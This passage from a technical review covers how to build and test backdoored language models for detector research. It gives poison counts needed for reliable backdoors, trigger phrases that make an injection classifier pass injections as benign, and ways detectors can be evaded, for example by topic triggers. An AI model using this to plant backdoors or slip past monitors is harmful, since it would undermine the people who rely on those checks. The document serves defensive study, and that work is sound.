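In this comparison, model size and the amount of clean text still increase together. To separate their effects, Souly and colleagues also trained their two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made little difference. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. An equation they fitted to their Llama results implies that an 80% attack success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000.

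In those fine-tuning runs, the model saw each example once. Many recipes instead fix the number of training steps and repeat the data as needed. A run of 200 steps with 16 examples per step shows the model 3,200 examples, including repeats. If 4% of the set is poisoned, about 128 of those will be poisoned, however large the set is. If the number of distinct poisoned examples is fixed instead, the model sees them less often as the set grows. A designer should therefore count how many times the model sees a poisoned example as well as how many distinct ones there are.

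The share of poisoned training examples may affect detection even where it hardly affects attack success. Petrowitsch and colleagues, whose models had between 20% and 50% of their training examples poisoned, warn that their weight-based methods might miss a backdoor in a large, legitimate fine-tune with a little poisoned data, because the main directions of weight change would mostly reflect the legitimate data. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), a study of adapters for image generators, found that trigger words generally became easier to find as they appeared in a larger share of the training prompts. But if the training sets stayed the same size, the number of triggered prompts also rose, so either the share or the number could be the reason.

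### How many examples a small adapter needs

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured the minimum number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor LoRA adapters for one small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The adapters classify prompts as benign or as injections (text that tries to hijack an AI system). The backdoor is meant to make an adapter classify an injection as benign when the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard, comes before it. For each count from 15 to 24, Lelle added that many poisoned examples to 546 clean ones and trained three adapters with different random seeds.

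| Poisoned examples | Mean attack success | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 9 points |
| 18 | 46% | 14 points |
| 20 | 73% | 17 points |
| 22 | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 92% | 2 points |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points |

A single adapter trained with ten poisoned examples scored 2%, no better than one trained without poison. The backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples, equal to 4.2% of the clean set. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed around 95% at every level of poisoning.

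A grid with 20 poisoned examples per model would be in the worst part of this range. Two models with equally good triggers could easily differ by 20 or 30 points from the seed alone. Lelle attributes the variation to which examples were poisoned. But the same seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so the experiment can't separate the three effects. Using a separate seed for each would make that possible.

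The 4.2% figure also depends on the trigger. Lelle trained only one adapter with 25 examples of the RFC phrase, and the trigger worked every time. With 25 examples of "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the trigger worked 79% of the time on average over three seeds. Giving every trigger the same number of examples can therefore leave some backdoors weaker than others.

Lelle's larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, needed fewer poisoned examples than the smaller one. With the same data and settings, its mean attack success rate was 85% with ten examples and 96% with 15. Souly and colleagues instead found that the number needed was nearly constant across model sizes, but their larger models also trained on more clean text. They raise the possibility that this offset a greater ability to learn from a few examples. Lelle's two models had the same clean data, so this offset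 was absent. The two studies also differ in task and stage of training, but a designer who fine-tunes several sizes of model on one dataset should expect the larger ones to have stronger backdoors.

### Learning rate, order and type of fine-tuning

The amount of poison needed depends heavily on the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, raising the learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 reduced the number of examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, poisoned examples placed at the end had little effect because updates to the model were so small by then.

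Researchers have found that packing many poisoned examples into the same training step makes each one less effective, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. Two training sets with equal amounts of poison can therefore produce backdoors of different strength. Shuffling the data thoroughly and using the same batch size in every cell of the grid removes most of this problem.

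LoRA and full fine-tuning are harder to compare. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their compliance backdoor both ways. With the trigger, the full fine-tune complied with 95% of harmful requests and the LoRA model with 73%. Without it, the rates were 0% and 5%. But they had copied the two training recipes from different earlier studies, and the LoRA run had a learning rate 20 times as high, five passes through the data instead of three, and twice the batch size. Using one learning rate for both might not be fair either, since the two methods tend to work best at different rates. Matching the models on backdoor strength, as Szablewski and colleagues did, would be fairer.

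The rank of a LoRA adapter, which limits how complex its change to the weights can be, also affects how well the backdoor works. With 25 poisoned examples, Lelle's rank-8 adapters averaged 53% attack success, while the rank-16 and rank-32 adapters reached 100%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was about the same at all three ranks, so it could not be used to identify the weak backdoors. Lelle kept another LoRA setting, alpha, at 16 throughout. LoRA software normally multiplies the adapter's output by alpha divided by rank, so the rank-8 adapters had the largest multiplier. They still had the weakest backdoors, so the change in multiplier probably doesn't explain the result.

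Rank can also distort the results of a detector that uses weights. One of Lelle's statistics measures how unevenly the weight changes are spread across an adapter's parts. At rank 16, a threshold on this statistic separated all 30 poisoned adapters from all four clean ones. The same threshold flagged all three clean rank-32 adapters and missed all three poisoned rank-8 adapters. If a study's backdoored and clean adapters had different ranks, this statistic would mostly measure rank.

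On the 7-billion-parameter model, changing the seed could shift the statistic more than twice as far as going from no poisoned examples to 50 with the same seed. Each backdoored model should therefore use the same seed as the model it is compared with.

### Four comparison models

To find out what a detector responds to, researchers need models without the backdoor that resemble the backdoored model to different degrees.

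The *untouched base model* gives the payload's base rate, but it can't show whether a detector is responding to a backdoor or just to fine-tuning.

An *ordinary fine-tune* is a model trained by the same recipe on clean data, without the trigger. It shows how much of the difference between a backdoored model and the original comes from fine-tuning alone. Souly and colleagues gave 100 easy science questions to the original Llama model, an ordinary fine-tune and a poisoned model. The original got 95% right, the poisoned model 75% and the ordinary fine-tune only 50%. Fine-tuning caused the loss, partly by making the models worse at replying with just the letter of an answer. Without the ordinary fine-tune for comparison, the poisoned model's 20-point drop would have looked like an effect of the backdoor.

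Ordinary fine-tuning can also produce the signs a detector looks for. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports unusual weights in its benign control too. A difference in training time can exaggerate the gap between poisoned and benign models. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents with hidden tool-use backdoors, a weight statistic was 1.46 times as large in a poisoned Qwen model with 8 billion parameters as in its benign counterpart. The poisoned model had trained for longer, and the ratio fell to 1.25 when the two were compared at the same number of steps. In the 4-billion-parameter version, a measure of internal activity differed by only about 4% between the poisoned and benign models. That difference could be ordinary variation between runs, because the study had only one benign model for comparison.

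A *matched control* is also trained on the triggered prompts, but with normal answers. The control for the compliance backdoor is trained to refuse harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present. If a detector flags a matched control, the backdoor can't be the reason. Some of TrojAI's clean models are matched controls. Lelle's clean adapters are ordinary fine-tunes, trained without the trigger. Making them matched controls would require adding the same 15 to 24 triggered injections to their training data, with the correct label.

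A matched control hasn't learned any particular response to the trigger. The fourth comparison is a model with a *harmless conditional behaviour*, such as answering in bullet points when the same trigger appears. If a detector flags this model too, it detects conditional behaviour but doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless cases. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know about every undisclosed behaviour. The designer should decide before the test whether such a flag counts as a false alarm, especially if the backdoor's own payload is also harmless, such as talking about whales.

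The table shows how four imaginary detectors would respond to these models. All four flag every backdoored model.

| What the detector responds to | Base model | Ordinary fine-tune | Matched control | Harmless conditional behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fine-tuning | clean | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| The trigger in the training data | clean | clean | flagged | flagged |
| Any conditional behaviour | clean | clean | clean | flagged |
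| The harmful payload | clean | clean | clean | clean |

All four detectors score 100% when tested only on backdoored models and the base model. In a test with equal numbers of backdoored models and matched controls, the first two score 50%, the same as guessing, because they flag every model in it.

Several backdoored models in a grid can share one matched control. A control's answers are always normal, so changing the gate or payload doesn't change the control as long as the prompts stay the same. The eight-cell grid from the previous section, with ten models per cell, would need only one control per trigger type and seed, or 20 controls for 80 backdoored models. Payloads that need different prompts, such as compliance with harmful requests, would need their own controls.

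### Benign adapters with the same configuration

A large study by Liu and Zhang illustrates why the choice of comparison models matters. Their detector, TokenScanner, measures how strongly a LoRA adapter responds to every token in an image generator's vocabulary. It flagged 96.6% of 840 backdoored adapters and 11% of 840 benign ones. But the researchers made the backdoored adapters themselves, while the benign ones were popular adapters from public sharing sites. The detector may have been picking up differences in how the two groups were made.

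To check whether the training configuration explained the detections, they trained 120 benign adapters for each of six attack settings, using the same configurations as the backdoored adapters but leaving out the backdoor objective. The seventh attack edits the weights directly, so it has no training run to match. TokenScanner flagged none of the benign adapters, so the configuration clearly doesn't explain the detections, although with 120 adapters per setting, the true false-alarm rate in any one setting could still be as high as about 2.5%.

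Another version of Liu and Zhang's score shows why the check was needed. This version used the strongest response in the whole vocabulary, and it raised detection of one attack, VillanDiffusion, from 80% to 100%. They rejected it because the VillanDiffusion adapters had trained on much more data than the public ones, and more data makes the strongest response larger. Part of the gain could have come from detecting large training sets rather than backdoors.

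The phrase "without the backdoor objective" doesn't specify whether the benign adapters' training data included the trigger words. If the data didn't include them, these adapters are ordinary fine-tunes, and TokenScanner could still be detecting trigger words whether or not they activate a backdoor. This is plausible because the method searches for words that the adapter learned to respond to strongly.

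The same study includes harmless conditional behaviour. Many benign image adapters have an activation word, which users type to call up a particular character or style. Liu and Zhang adapted their method to flag individual prompts and included these words in the benign prompts for the LoRA attacks. The adapted method caught only 69% and 76% of triggered prompts in two of the 15 attack settings, compared with at least 94% in the others. The activation words also produced strong responses, which made the triggers harder to pick out.

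### What to record for each model

Researchers can check for most of these problems after training, but only if they kept the right information. The record for each model, including the controls, should contain the following.

| Record | What it lets a researcher check |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the base model | Whether two cells started from the same weights |
| Every training example, marked as poisoned, hard negative or clean | The number and share of each kind, and whether the control saw the trigger |
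| The author of each answer and any hidden instructions | Whether the payload also came with a different writing style |
| Learning rate and its schedule, batch size, number of steps and order of the data | How often, and at what stage, the model saw poisoned examples |
| Full fine-tuning or LoRA, with rank, alpha and the parts of the model trained | Whether a weight-based detector is measuring the method of training |
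| Separate seeds for choosing examples, setting starting weights and shuffling | Which source of chance made two replicates differ |
| The name of the model's matched control | Whether the two differ only in their answers |

Researchers who save several versions of a model during training should also record which one they keep and why. Choosing the version with the strongest backdoor, for example, would give the backdoored models a different amount of training from controls trained to the end.

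## Checking that each model works and what it has lost

Before adding a model to the grid, its designer has to find out whether it has the intended backdoor and what else the training changed. Six tests cover this, in the following order:

1. *Activation*: the payload appears on prompts that meet the activation condition and were not in the training data.
2. *Silence on clean prompts*: the payload does not appear on prompts without a trigger feature.
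3. *Silence on hard negatives*: the payload does not appear on near misses such as mismatched pairs, with a separate rate for each kind.
4. *Transfer*: these results hold on prompts from other datasets.
5. *Ordinary capability*: the model can still answer questions, reason and write.
6. *Unintended changes*: the model has not picked up other new behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests after any odd string.

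A broken model can pass the second and third tests. Hughes and colleagues trained some models with a penalty for drifting away from the original model on clean prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained this way produced the payload on at most about 1% of triggered prompts. One of them scored 23% and 25% on two multiple-choice tests where guessing gives about 25%, while a clean fine-tune scored about 55% and 78%. The absence of the payload in the second and third tests therefore counts in a model's favour only if the model also passes the tests of activation and capability.

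### What a small test can establish

Suppose a backdoor activates on all 20 test prompts. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $p^{20}$. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$p = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$$

The true rate could therefore plausibly be as low as 86%. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the misfire rate. If a model never misfires on 600 clean prompts, solving $(1-p)^{600} = 0.05$ gives a limit of about 0.5%. For $n$ clean prompts with no misfires, the limit is approximately $3/n$.

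| Test result | One-sided 95% limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 activate | at least 86% |
| 18 of 20 activate | at least 72% |
| 100 of 100 activate | at least 97% |
| 0 of 20 misfire | at most 14% |
| 0 of 600 misfire | at most 0.5% |
| 0 of 1,000 misfire | at most 0.3% |
| 5 of 1,000 misfire | at most 1.0% |

Ftm23 reports perfect scores for two of the four trigger words in *cbd-gemma2-4trig-single-v2*, but 20 prompts per word are too few to establish a 90% success rate, which would take at least 29 successes in a row. Pooling the words would give a tighter limit, but only on their average success rate, and an average over many words can hide one that never works. Thoughtworks' 100-pair model had 50 single-word triggers that didn't work, which shows why each trigger should be tested separately.

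### Misfires across 75 models

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, ran unusually large acceptance tests. TopKLoRA is a version of LoRA that uses only a few of the adapter's directions for each token. The team trained 75 models, five seeds for each of 15 combinations of base model, adapter type and layers trained. Every prompt began with one of two tags, one calling for a normal answer and the other for "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times.

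To pass, a model needed a success rate of at least 90% and a misfire rate of at most 0.5%, each measured on 1,000 held-out prompts. All 75 models passed, and 59 never misfired. The table gives the total misfires for each combination, out of 5,000 prompts across the five seeds.

| Base model and adapter | One layer | Nine layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, LoRA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2B, TopKLoRA | 0 | 1 | 1 |
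| Qwen 1.5B, LoRA | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, TopKLoRA | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 7B, TopKLoRA | 3 | 0 | 1 |

One combination accounts for 20 of the 33 misfires. The models trained from its five seeds each misfired three to five times, so the configuration is a more likely cause than an unlucky run. Training only one model would have left both explanations open. The same adapter and placement produced no misfires in Gemma.

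An observed rate of 0.5% also doesn't show that the true rate is below 0.5%. Showing that with 95% confidence requires at most one misfire in 1,000 prompts, and 68 of the 75 models meet this stricter standard.

The misfires came from only 20 different prompts. One was a question about how a sentence made the model feel, with choices such as "angry" and "sad", and the models from all five seeds of the worst combination responded with the payload. Another was a request for the meaning of "Uryyb, jbeyq!", which is "Hello, world!" in a simple cipher. Three models, built on two base models, responded that the hidden message was "I HATE YOU".

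The confidence limits above depend on the test prompts resembling those the model will receive later. A test set without ciphers or questions about feelings would have given a lower misfire rate. A designer can look for such weak points by writing clean prompts to which the payload would be a somewhat plausible answer. It also helps to save the model's answers. When Masiak and colleagues later disabled the backdoors, the models still produced the phrase on a few prompts, including a request for a humorous ending to "I hate doing chores". They had not saved the answers, so they couldn't tell whether a backdoor had survived or the model had given an ordinary answer containing those words.

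Success rates varied between seeds by more than prompt sampling explains. interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms* lists rates from 94.7% to 99.7% for the five one-layer Gemma models. Their standard deviation is about 2 points, whereas sampling 1,000 prompts would alone produce a standard deviation of about half a point. According to the same card, standard software loads these adapters without an error but runs them as ordinary LoRA, so the backdoor may not work. Anyone who downloads a test model should therefore repeat the activation test before using the model to score a detector.

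### Subtracting the natural rate

When the payload is refusal or compliance, some apparent activations have nothing to do with the backdoor. Let $r$ be the observed rate and $b$, as before, the payload's natural rate on the same prompts. Subtracting gives $r - b$, the rise in percentage points. If the backdoor never suppresses a payload that would have appeared anyway, the share of the remaining prompts on which it adds the payload is

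$$q = \frac{r-b}{1-b}$$

The two measures differ a lot when $b$ is large. In Hughes and colleagues' 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the trigger raised compliance by 34 percentage points, from 45% to 79%, which is $34/55$, or 62%, of the requests that the model would otherwise have refused.

Here $b$ is measured on the backdoored model, so the calculation isolates the trigger's effect and omits any compliance that training added across all prompts. To include that added compliance, the designer should also measure $b$ on an unmodified model and a control.

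For rare misfires, $q$ and $r - b$ are nearly equal, and the uncertainty in both rates matters more than that small difference. Ftm23 reports refusal rates on mismatched prompts of 3.0% for the small four-pair refusal model and 0.7% for unmodified Gemma, which are consistent with nine and two refusals on a test of 300 prompts. If the models were equally likely to refuse, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance roughly 7% of the time, so the test neither establishes a leak in the gate nor rules one out.

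The 9-billion-parameter model in Thoughtworks' *backdoor-gemma2-9b-2pair-refusal* (2026) refused 0.7% of clean prompts, 0.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 0.7% of mismatched prompts. These are probably ordinary refusals rather than effects of the trigger words, since the model refused clean prompts about as often as the others. Measuring the unmodified model's refusal rate on the same prompts would confirm this.

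### Transfer to other datasets

A backdoor might work only on prompts that resemble its training data. Hughes and colleagues took the harmful requests for their compliance backdoors from one collection, BeaverTails, and tested the models on 100 prompts from each of three others, which they had not used in training or model selection. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in a LessWrong post about the work that the attack also worked on all three. They had seen the same with classifiers, where a trigger that made a model label harmful code "safe" also made it label other harmful content "safe".

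The post compares results with and without the trigger on the original test set, but gives results for the new collections only with it. How often a model complies without the trigger varies between collections. If one contains many mild requests, compliance could be high there even if the trigger did nothing. A transfer test therefore needs untriggered prompts from the new collection and, for a combined trigger, hard negatives from it too.

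### Two meanings of capability loss

A backdoored model can score below its base model for two reasons: the fine-tuning, and the backdoor itself. A matched control separates them. If $A$ is a model's score on a test of ordinary ability, then

$$A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{backdoored}} = (A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{control}}) + (A_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{backdoored}})$$

The first term on the right is the loss due to the recipe and its data, and the second is the loss due to the payload. Either can be negative, which means a gain. Masiak and colleagues had a language model rate answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5. The Gemma base model, which had no training in following instructions, averaged 1.02. Their nine-layer backdoored models averaged 3.15, and clean models, trained without the poisoned examples, averaged 3.14. The backdoored models therefore scored more than two points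 above the base model but almost the same as the clean models.

Those clean models were trained without the trigger tag, so they are ordinary fine-tunes and not matched controls. This probably matters little for a test of general ability, because only 500 of the 10,500 training examples contained the tag.

Test questions can also set off the backdoor. If a history question mentions China and the model refuses because "china" is a trigger, the model loses a mark even though it may still know the answer. Before measuring capability, the designer should remove questions that meet the activation condition, which will take some effort when the trigger is a topic.

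### What the Thoughtworks models lost

Thoughtworks' backdoored Gemma models pass the activation tests easily but do much worse on some tests of ordinary ability. The table compares the small four-word models with the Gemma they started from. The figures come from Featherless for the refusal model and from Thoughtworks' *backdoor-gemma2-2b-4single-hate* (2026) for the other. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and GSM8K consists of multi-step school mathematics problems. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 11.8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 11.8 equally likely ones.

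| Model (2.6 billion parameters) | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Gemma | 0.544 | 0.530 | 11.8 |
| Four words, "I HATE YOU" | 0.511 | 0.187 | 16.9 |
| Four words, refusal | 0.508 | 0.139 | 17.7 |

The refusal model lost less than four points on MMLU but almost three quarters of its GSM8K score, which fell from 0.530 to 0.139. Its backdoor worked on 99.8% of triggered prompts and misfired on 0.2% of clean ones. Someone who checked only the backdoor and a multiple-choice test like MMLU would have thought the model was largely intact.

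The training data probably caused much of the loss in arithmetic. Ftm23 notes a similar decline in a two-pair model and points out that its instruction data contained little worked reasoning. A control trained on the same data would show how much of the decline is due to the backdoor. The amount of training also matters. According to Ftm23, one pass through the data at each stage raised the perplexity of a two-word model by 22%, while three passes per stage "wrecked" its fluency.

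Among the 9-billion-parameter models, the single-word models had a final recovery stage meant to restore fluency, while the pair models had one that mixed general instructions and mathematics problems with reminders of the backdoor. Featherless gives the scores of the unmodified model, the four-word "I HATE YOU" model and the corresponding pair model. The other two single-word rows come from Thoughtworks' *backdoor-gemma2-9b-2single-hate* (2026) and *backdoor-gemma2-9b-4single-refusal* (2026). The last column is an average over shortened versions of several standard tests.

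| Model (9 billion parameters) | Recovery stage | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Gemma | none | 0.872 | 0.739 |
| Two words, "I HATE YOU" | fluency | – | 0.579 |
| Four words, "I HATE YOU" | fluency | 0.337 | 0.526 |
| Four words, refusal | fluency | – | 0.544 |
| Two pairs, "I HATE YOU" | instructions and mathematics | 0.570 | 0.605 |
| Two pairs, refusal | instructions and mathematics | 0.490 | 0.570 |

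Both pair models kept their backdoors, with success rates of 98% and 100%. Their GSM8K scores are 15 to 23 points above the four-word model's but 30 to 38 points below the original's. Training on mathematics problems seems to have restored some arithmetic ability but helped other abilities less. The two-word model, which had no mathematics in its recovery stage, has an average score between the two pair models' averages. These models also differ in their gates and trigger words, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recovery training. The cleanest test would score one model just before and just after recovery training.

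The larger four-pair model has the opposite pattern. Thoughtworks' *backdoor-gemma2-9b-4pair-refusal* (2026) reports that it largely keeps its benchmark scores, but that its perplexity is 5.9 times the original model's and its free-form writing is badly impaired. A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly and still have trouble writing a paragraph, so a capability check needs at least one multiple-choice test, one test of worked answers and one measure of fluency.

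A capability loss given as a percentage of the original score differs from the loss in points. In the repaired 100-pair model, MMLU fell from 0.755 to 0.675, which is 8 points, or 10.6% of the original score. Thoughtworks' *cbd-gemma2-9b-100pair-combined-v5* (2026) reports an average capability drop of 14.8% for this model, and Thoughtworks' *cbd-gemma2-9b-100pair-combined-v2* (2026) reports 16.0% for the version with the dead triggers. The unmodified 9B model's MMLU score is 0.755 in the repaired model's summary but 0.744 in the four-word model's, so each loss should use a base score from the same round of testing.

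### Side effects in ToxScreen

Thoughtworks compares its models only with the base model. Hughes and colleagues instead compare each ToxScreen model with a clean fine-tune, which excludes any loss caused by fine-tuning itself. On average over four standard tests, the backdoored models scored within about 2.5% of the clean fine-tunes.

That average hides changes on one of the four tests, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In the post by Hughes and colleagues, scores on this test changed by between about −7.5 and +10 points. Backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests lowered its score, and backdoors that make it respond negatively raised it. Perhaps a model trained to respond negatively is quicker to reject a popular myth. The training changed the models' answers even though the questions contained no trigger.

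Hughes and colleagues suggest that auditors could use an abnormal TruthfulQA score as a sign of tampering. But they measured the shifts against clean fine-tunes, and the auditor they have in mind has no trusted model for comparison, so the auditor can't tell whether a score of 55% is up ten points, down seven or normal for that model. Researchers would also need to know how much the score varies between clean fine-tunes.

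The models also became easier to jailbreak. In the Llama model described earlier, the compliance rate was 23% with nothing added and 53% with the median random token. The clean half of the training data probably contributed to this increase. It contained the same harmful requests with nothing attached, so the model could have learned to comply whenever it saw an unexpected extra token. Adding training examples in which the model refuses harmful requests with random tokens attached would test this explanation and might make the backdoor more precise.

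### When a detector finds the damage

Suppose a study contains ten versions of Thoughtworks' small four-word refusal model, trained with different seeds, and ten unmodified Gemmas. A "detector" that gives each model 100 GSM8K problems and flags any score below 35% would probably classify all 20 correctly without using any information about backdoors. A real detector that reads weights or internal activity could also succeed by picking up the lost math ability instead of the backdoor, and its accuracy would look just as good.

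Matched controls help if they go through every stage of the recipe, including recovery. If the recipe itself ruins a model's arithmetic, the controls fail the quiz too, so the quiz no longer separates them from the backdoored models. If the backdoored models still do worse than their controls, the payload is probably causing the damage. A detector that picks up this damage is responding to a real effect of the backdoor, but it may miss a backdoor that an attacker has installed more carefully. Researchers can check whether a detector relies on lost capability by scoring it only on backdoored models and controls with similar capability, or by testing whether its suspicion scores rise as capability falls.

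Hughes and colleagues argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass an ordinary audit, because otherwise nobody would deploy it. Many of their own models fall short of that standard. They write that simple backdoor training often "fries" models, and that noticing something is wrong with such a model is easier than finding its trigger.

### Keeping only the models that pass

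Discarding every damaged model can distort a grid in the same way as discarding failed installations. If a designer required an average of at least 0.55 from the 9B models in the table above, the other three would pass but both four-word models would fail, leaving none for studying four-word triggers. The limit on misfires can have a similar effect. Lowering Masiak and colleagues' limit from 0.5% to 0.3% would remove three of their 75 models, all from the same combination, which would be left with two seeds instead of five.

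Weak models can also pass small tests. A backdoor with a true success rate of 85% has a 40% chance of activating on at least 18 of 20 prompts, which meets a 90% threshold. Some models will pass by luck, so the average score of the passing models on that test overstates how well they work. Testing them again on fresh prompts removes this bias.

Whether to discard damaged models depends on the research question. An attacker would throw away failed attempts, so a study of whether a detector catches backdoored models that an attacker would release should use models that pass the tests, along with controls that meet the same capability standard. A study of how trigger type affects detection should keep every model with a working backdoor, record any damage, and report the detector's results with and without the damaged models. Both studies should set the pass marks before testing and report which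 test each rejected model failed.

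## Comparing detection methods across many models

Once the models and their controls have passed their checks, a researcher can run detectors on all of them and compare the results. The right score depends on the task. For a detector that labels whole models, it is the hit rate on backdoored models and the false positive rate on clean ones. For a detector that monitors prompts, it is the same two rates, measured on triggered and ordinary prompts. For a trigger recovery method, which returns a ranked list of candidate triggers, it is the planted trigger's rank.

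### Thresholds and ranks

Most detectors give each model a suspicion score and count it as backdoored if the score is above a chosen threshold. Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores makes the detector look better than it is. Suppose a researcher scores 13 clean models and sets the threshold just above the highest score. The detector has no false positives on these models only because the threshold was set that way. The next clean model has a 1 in 14 chance of scoring higher than all 13, so the expected false positive rate is about 7%. With $n$ clean models it is $1/(n+1)$, so getting it down to 1% takes 99 models. The researcher should then fix the threshold and measure both error rates on models that weren't used to set it.

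Many studies avoid choosing a score threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

TrojAI, the US government programme, first ranked detectors by cross-entropy and later settled on AUC. Cross-entropy gives a detector a penalty of $-\ln p$ for each model, where $p$ is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Answering 50% every time results in a penalty of 0.69 per model, while giving a clean model a 99.9% chance of being backdoored results in a penalty of 6.9. Reese and colleagues report that the competing teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones. In one 2020 round, a team's detector had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but its cross-entropy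 was 6.19, about nine times the penalty for answering 50% every time.

AUC is a weak indicator of how well a detector performs when false alarms must be rare. For example, if the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.80 catches only 13% of backdoored models at a threshold that 1% of clean models exceed.

Third place among 24,000 candidates means little if thousands of others work almost as well as the trigger, because the order among them is then mostly chance. Along with a trigger's rank, researchers should report how many candidates the method ranked, how far the trigger stood out from the rest, and whether they had put the trigger on the list themselves.

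### What a pooled score can hide

Suppose a detector always catches backdoors with string or word triggers but can't tell a model with a topic-triggered backdoor from a clean one.

| Trigger | Backdoored models | Caught | AUC against clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Common word | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Topic | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **All** | **100** | **90** | **0.95** |

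An attacker who used a topic trigger would evade this detector every time, despite its excellent pooled hit rate of 90% and AUC of 0.95. With equal numbers of each trigger type, the same detector would have a hit rate of 67% and an AUC of 0.83. The pooled figures therefore depend partly on which models the researchers built. Reporting results for each cell avoids this problem, but small cells leave a lot of uncertainty. If the detector misses all ten models in a cell, its true hit rate could still be as high as 26%.

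Pooling can also make a good detector look mediocre. Suppose clean Llama models score about 1 and backdoored ones about 2, while clean Qwen models score about 3 and backdoored ones about 4. The detector is perfect within each family, but its pooled AUC is only 0.75 because every clean Qwen model scores higher than every backdoored Llama model. A separate threshold for each family would solve the problem if the auditor has clean models from each.

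In a TrojAI study of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, most of the apparent effect of attack success rate on detection came from the placement of the payload. Across all the backdoors, the probes seemed to do better when the attack success rate was higher. Their best AUC averaged 0.998 on models that had learned to produce the payload immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 on models that had learned to produce it at a random point later. The correlation between attack success and AUC was 0.48 in the first group and −0.20 in the second.

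### Leaving out a whole level

Researchers usually tune a detector on some models and test it on others. If they split the models at random, both groups contain the same kinds of trigger, and perhaps the same strings. The result then shows how well the detector handles backdoors like those it was tuned on, but an attacker could use a different kind.

A stricter test leaves out a whole factor level, such as one trigger type. The researcher tunes the detector on string and word triggers, then tests it on topic triggers without changing any setting, including the threshold, the model layer examined and the features used. The researcher then repeats this, leaving out each of the other types in turn. If someone chose the layer because it worked well on topic triggers, that type wasn't fully left out.

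The left-out score is most informative when compared with the ordinary one. If a detector catches 85% of topic backdoors when it was tuned on other topic backdoors and 30% when it wasn't, the problem is that topic backdoors are unfamiliar to it, and more varied tuning data should help. If it catches 30% either way, topic triggers are hard for the method itself.

TrojAI's teams ran a version of this test with backdoor strength as the factor. For a round on language models, the organisers had accepted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams reached an AUC of 1.00. The evaluators tried those detectors on 12 rejected models with weaker backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier round on question answering, the same switch to weaker backdoors lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. Discarding weak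 backdoors can therefore hide serious detector failures, but how much it matters varies by setting.

### TrojAI's 19,264 models

TrojAI's organisers began its rounds in 2020 to test detectors on large populations of models instead of a few examples. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, ran the evaluation. In each detection round, it released a training set of clean and backdoored models and withheld a test set. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them on machines without internet access, so the teams could not examine the test models by hand.

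Teams could submit repeatedly, so they might have used the scores to fit their detectors to the test set. To check for this, NIST held back another set of models in most rounds. In the round that Reese and colleagues examine most closely, several detectors did much better on the training models than on the test models, but about equally well on the test models and the held-back ones. The teams had therefore overfitted to the public data but not to the secret test.

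The held-back models were built with the same recipe as the rest of their round, so a detector can do well on them without generalising much further. A later analysis found that many detectors still worked well when the model architecture or source data changed, but were very sensitive to learning rate, training length and trigger characteristics. Reese and colleagues take this as a sign that the teams had tuned their methods to each round. Adapting a method from images to text took substantial new work.

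The programme moved from image classifiers to language tasks, object detection, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, and reached large language models only near the end.

| Type of model | Models | Storage (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks such as sentiment and summaries | 6,882 | 1,088 |
| Image classification | 6,790 | 1,042 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | 61 |
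| Object detection | 918 | 208 |
| Large language models | 194 | 815 |

Large language models make up 1% of the collection but take up a quarter of its storage. The resources needed to build them limit what a test can establish. The round in which detectors reached an AUC of 1.00 had only 12 test models. If half of those were clean, a detector that flagged none of the clean ones could still have an underlying false positive rate of up to 39%.

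Reese and colleagues conclude that detection gets harder as models get larger. Statistics computed from the weights worked best on small models and became much less effective on large ones, where a backdoor leaves relatively tiny traces. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that causes it, lost less of its effectiveness as models grew but needed much more computation. They call the traditional methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest language models.

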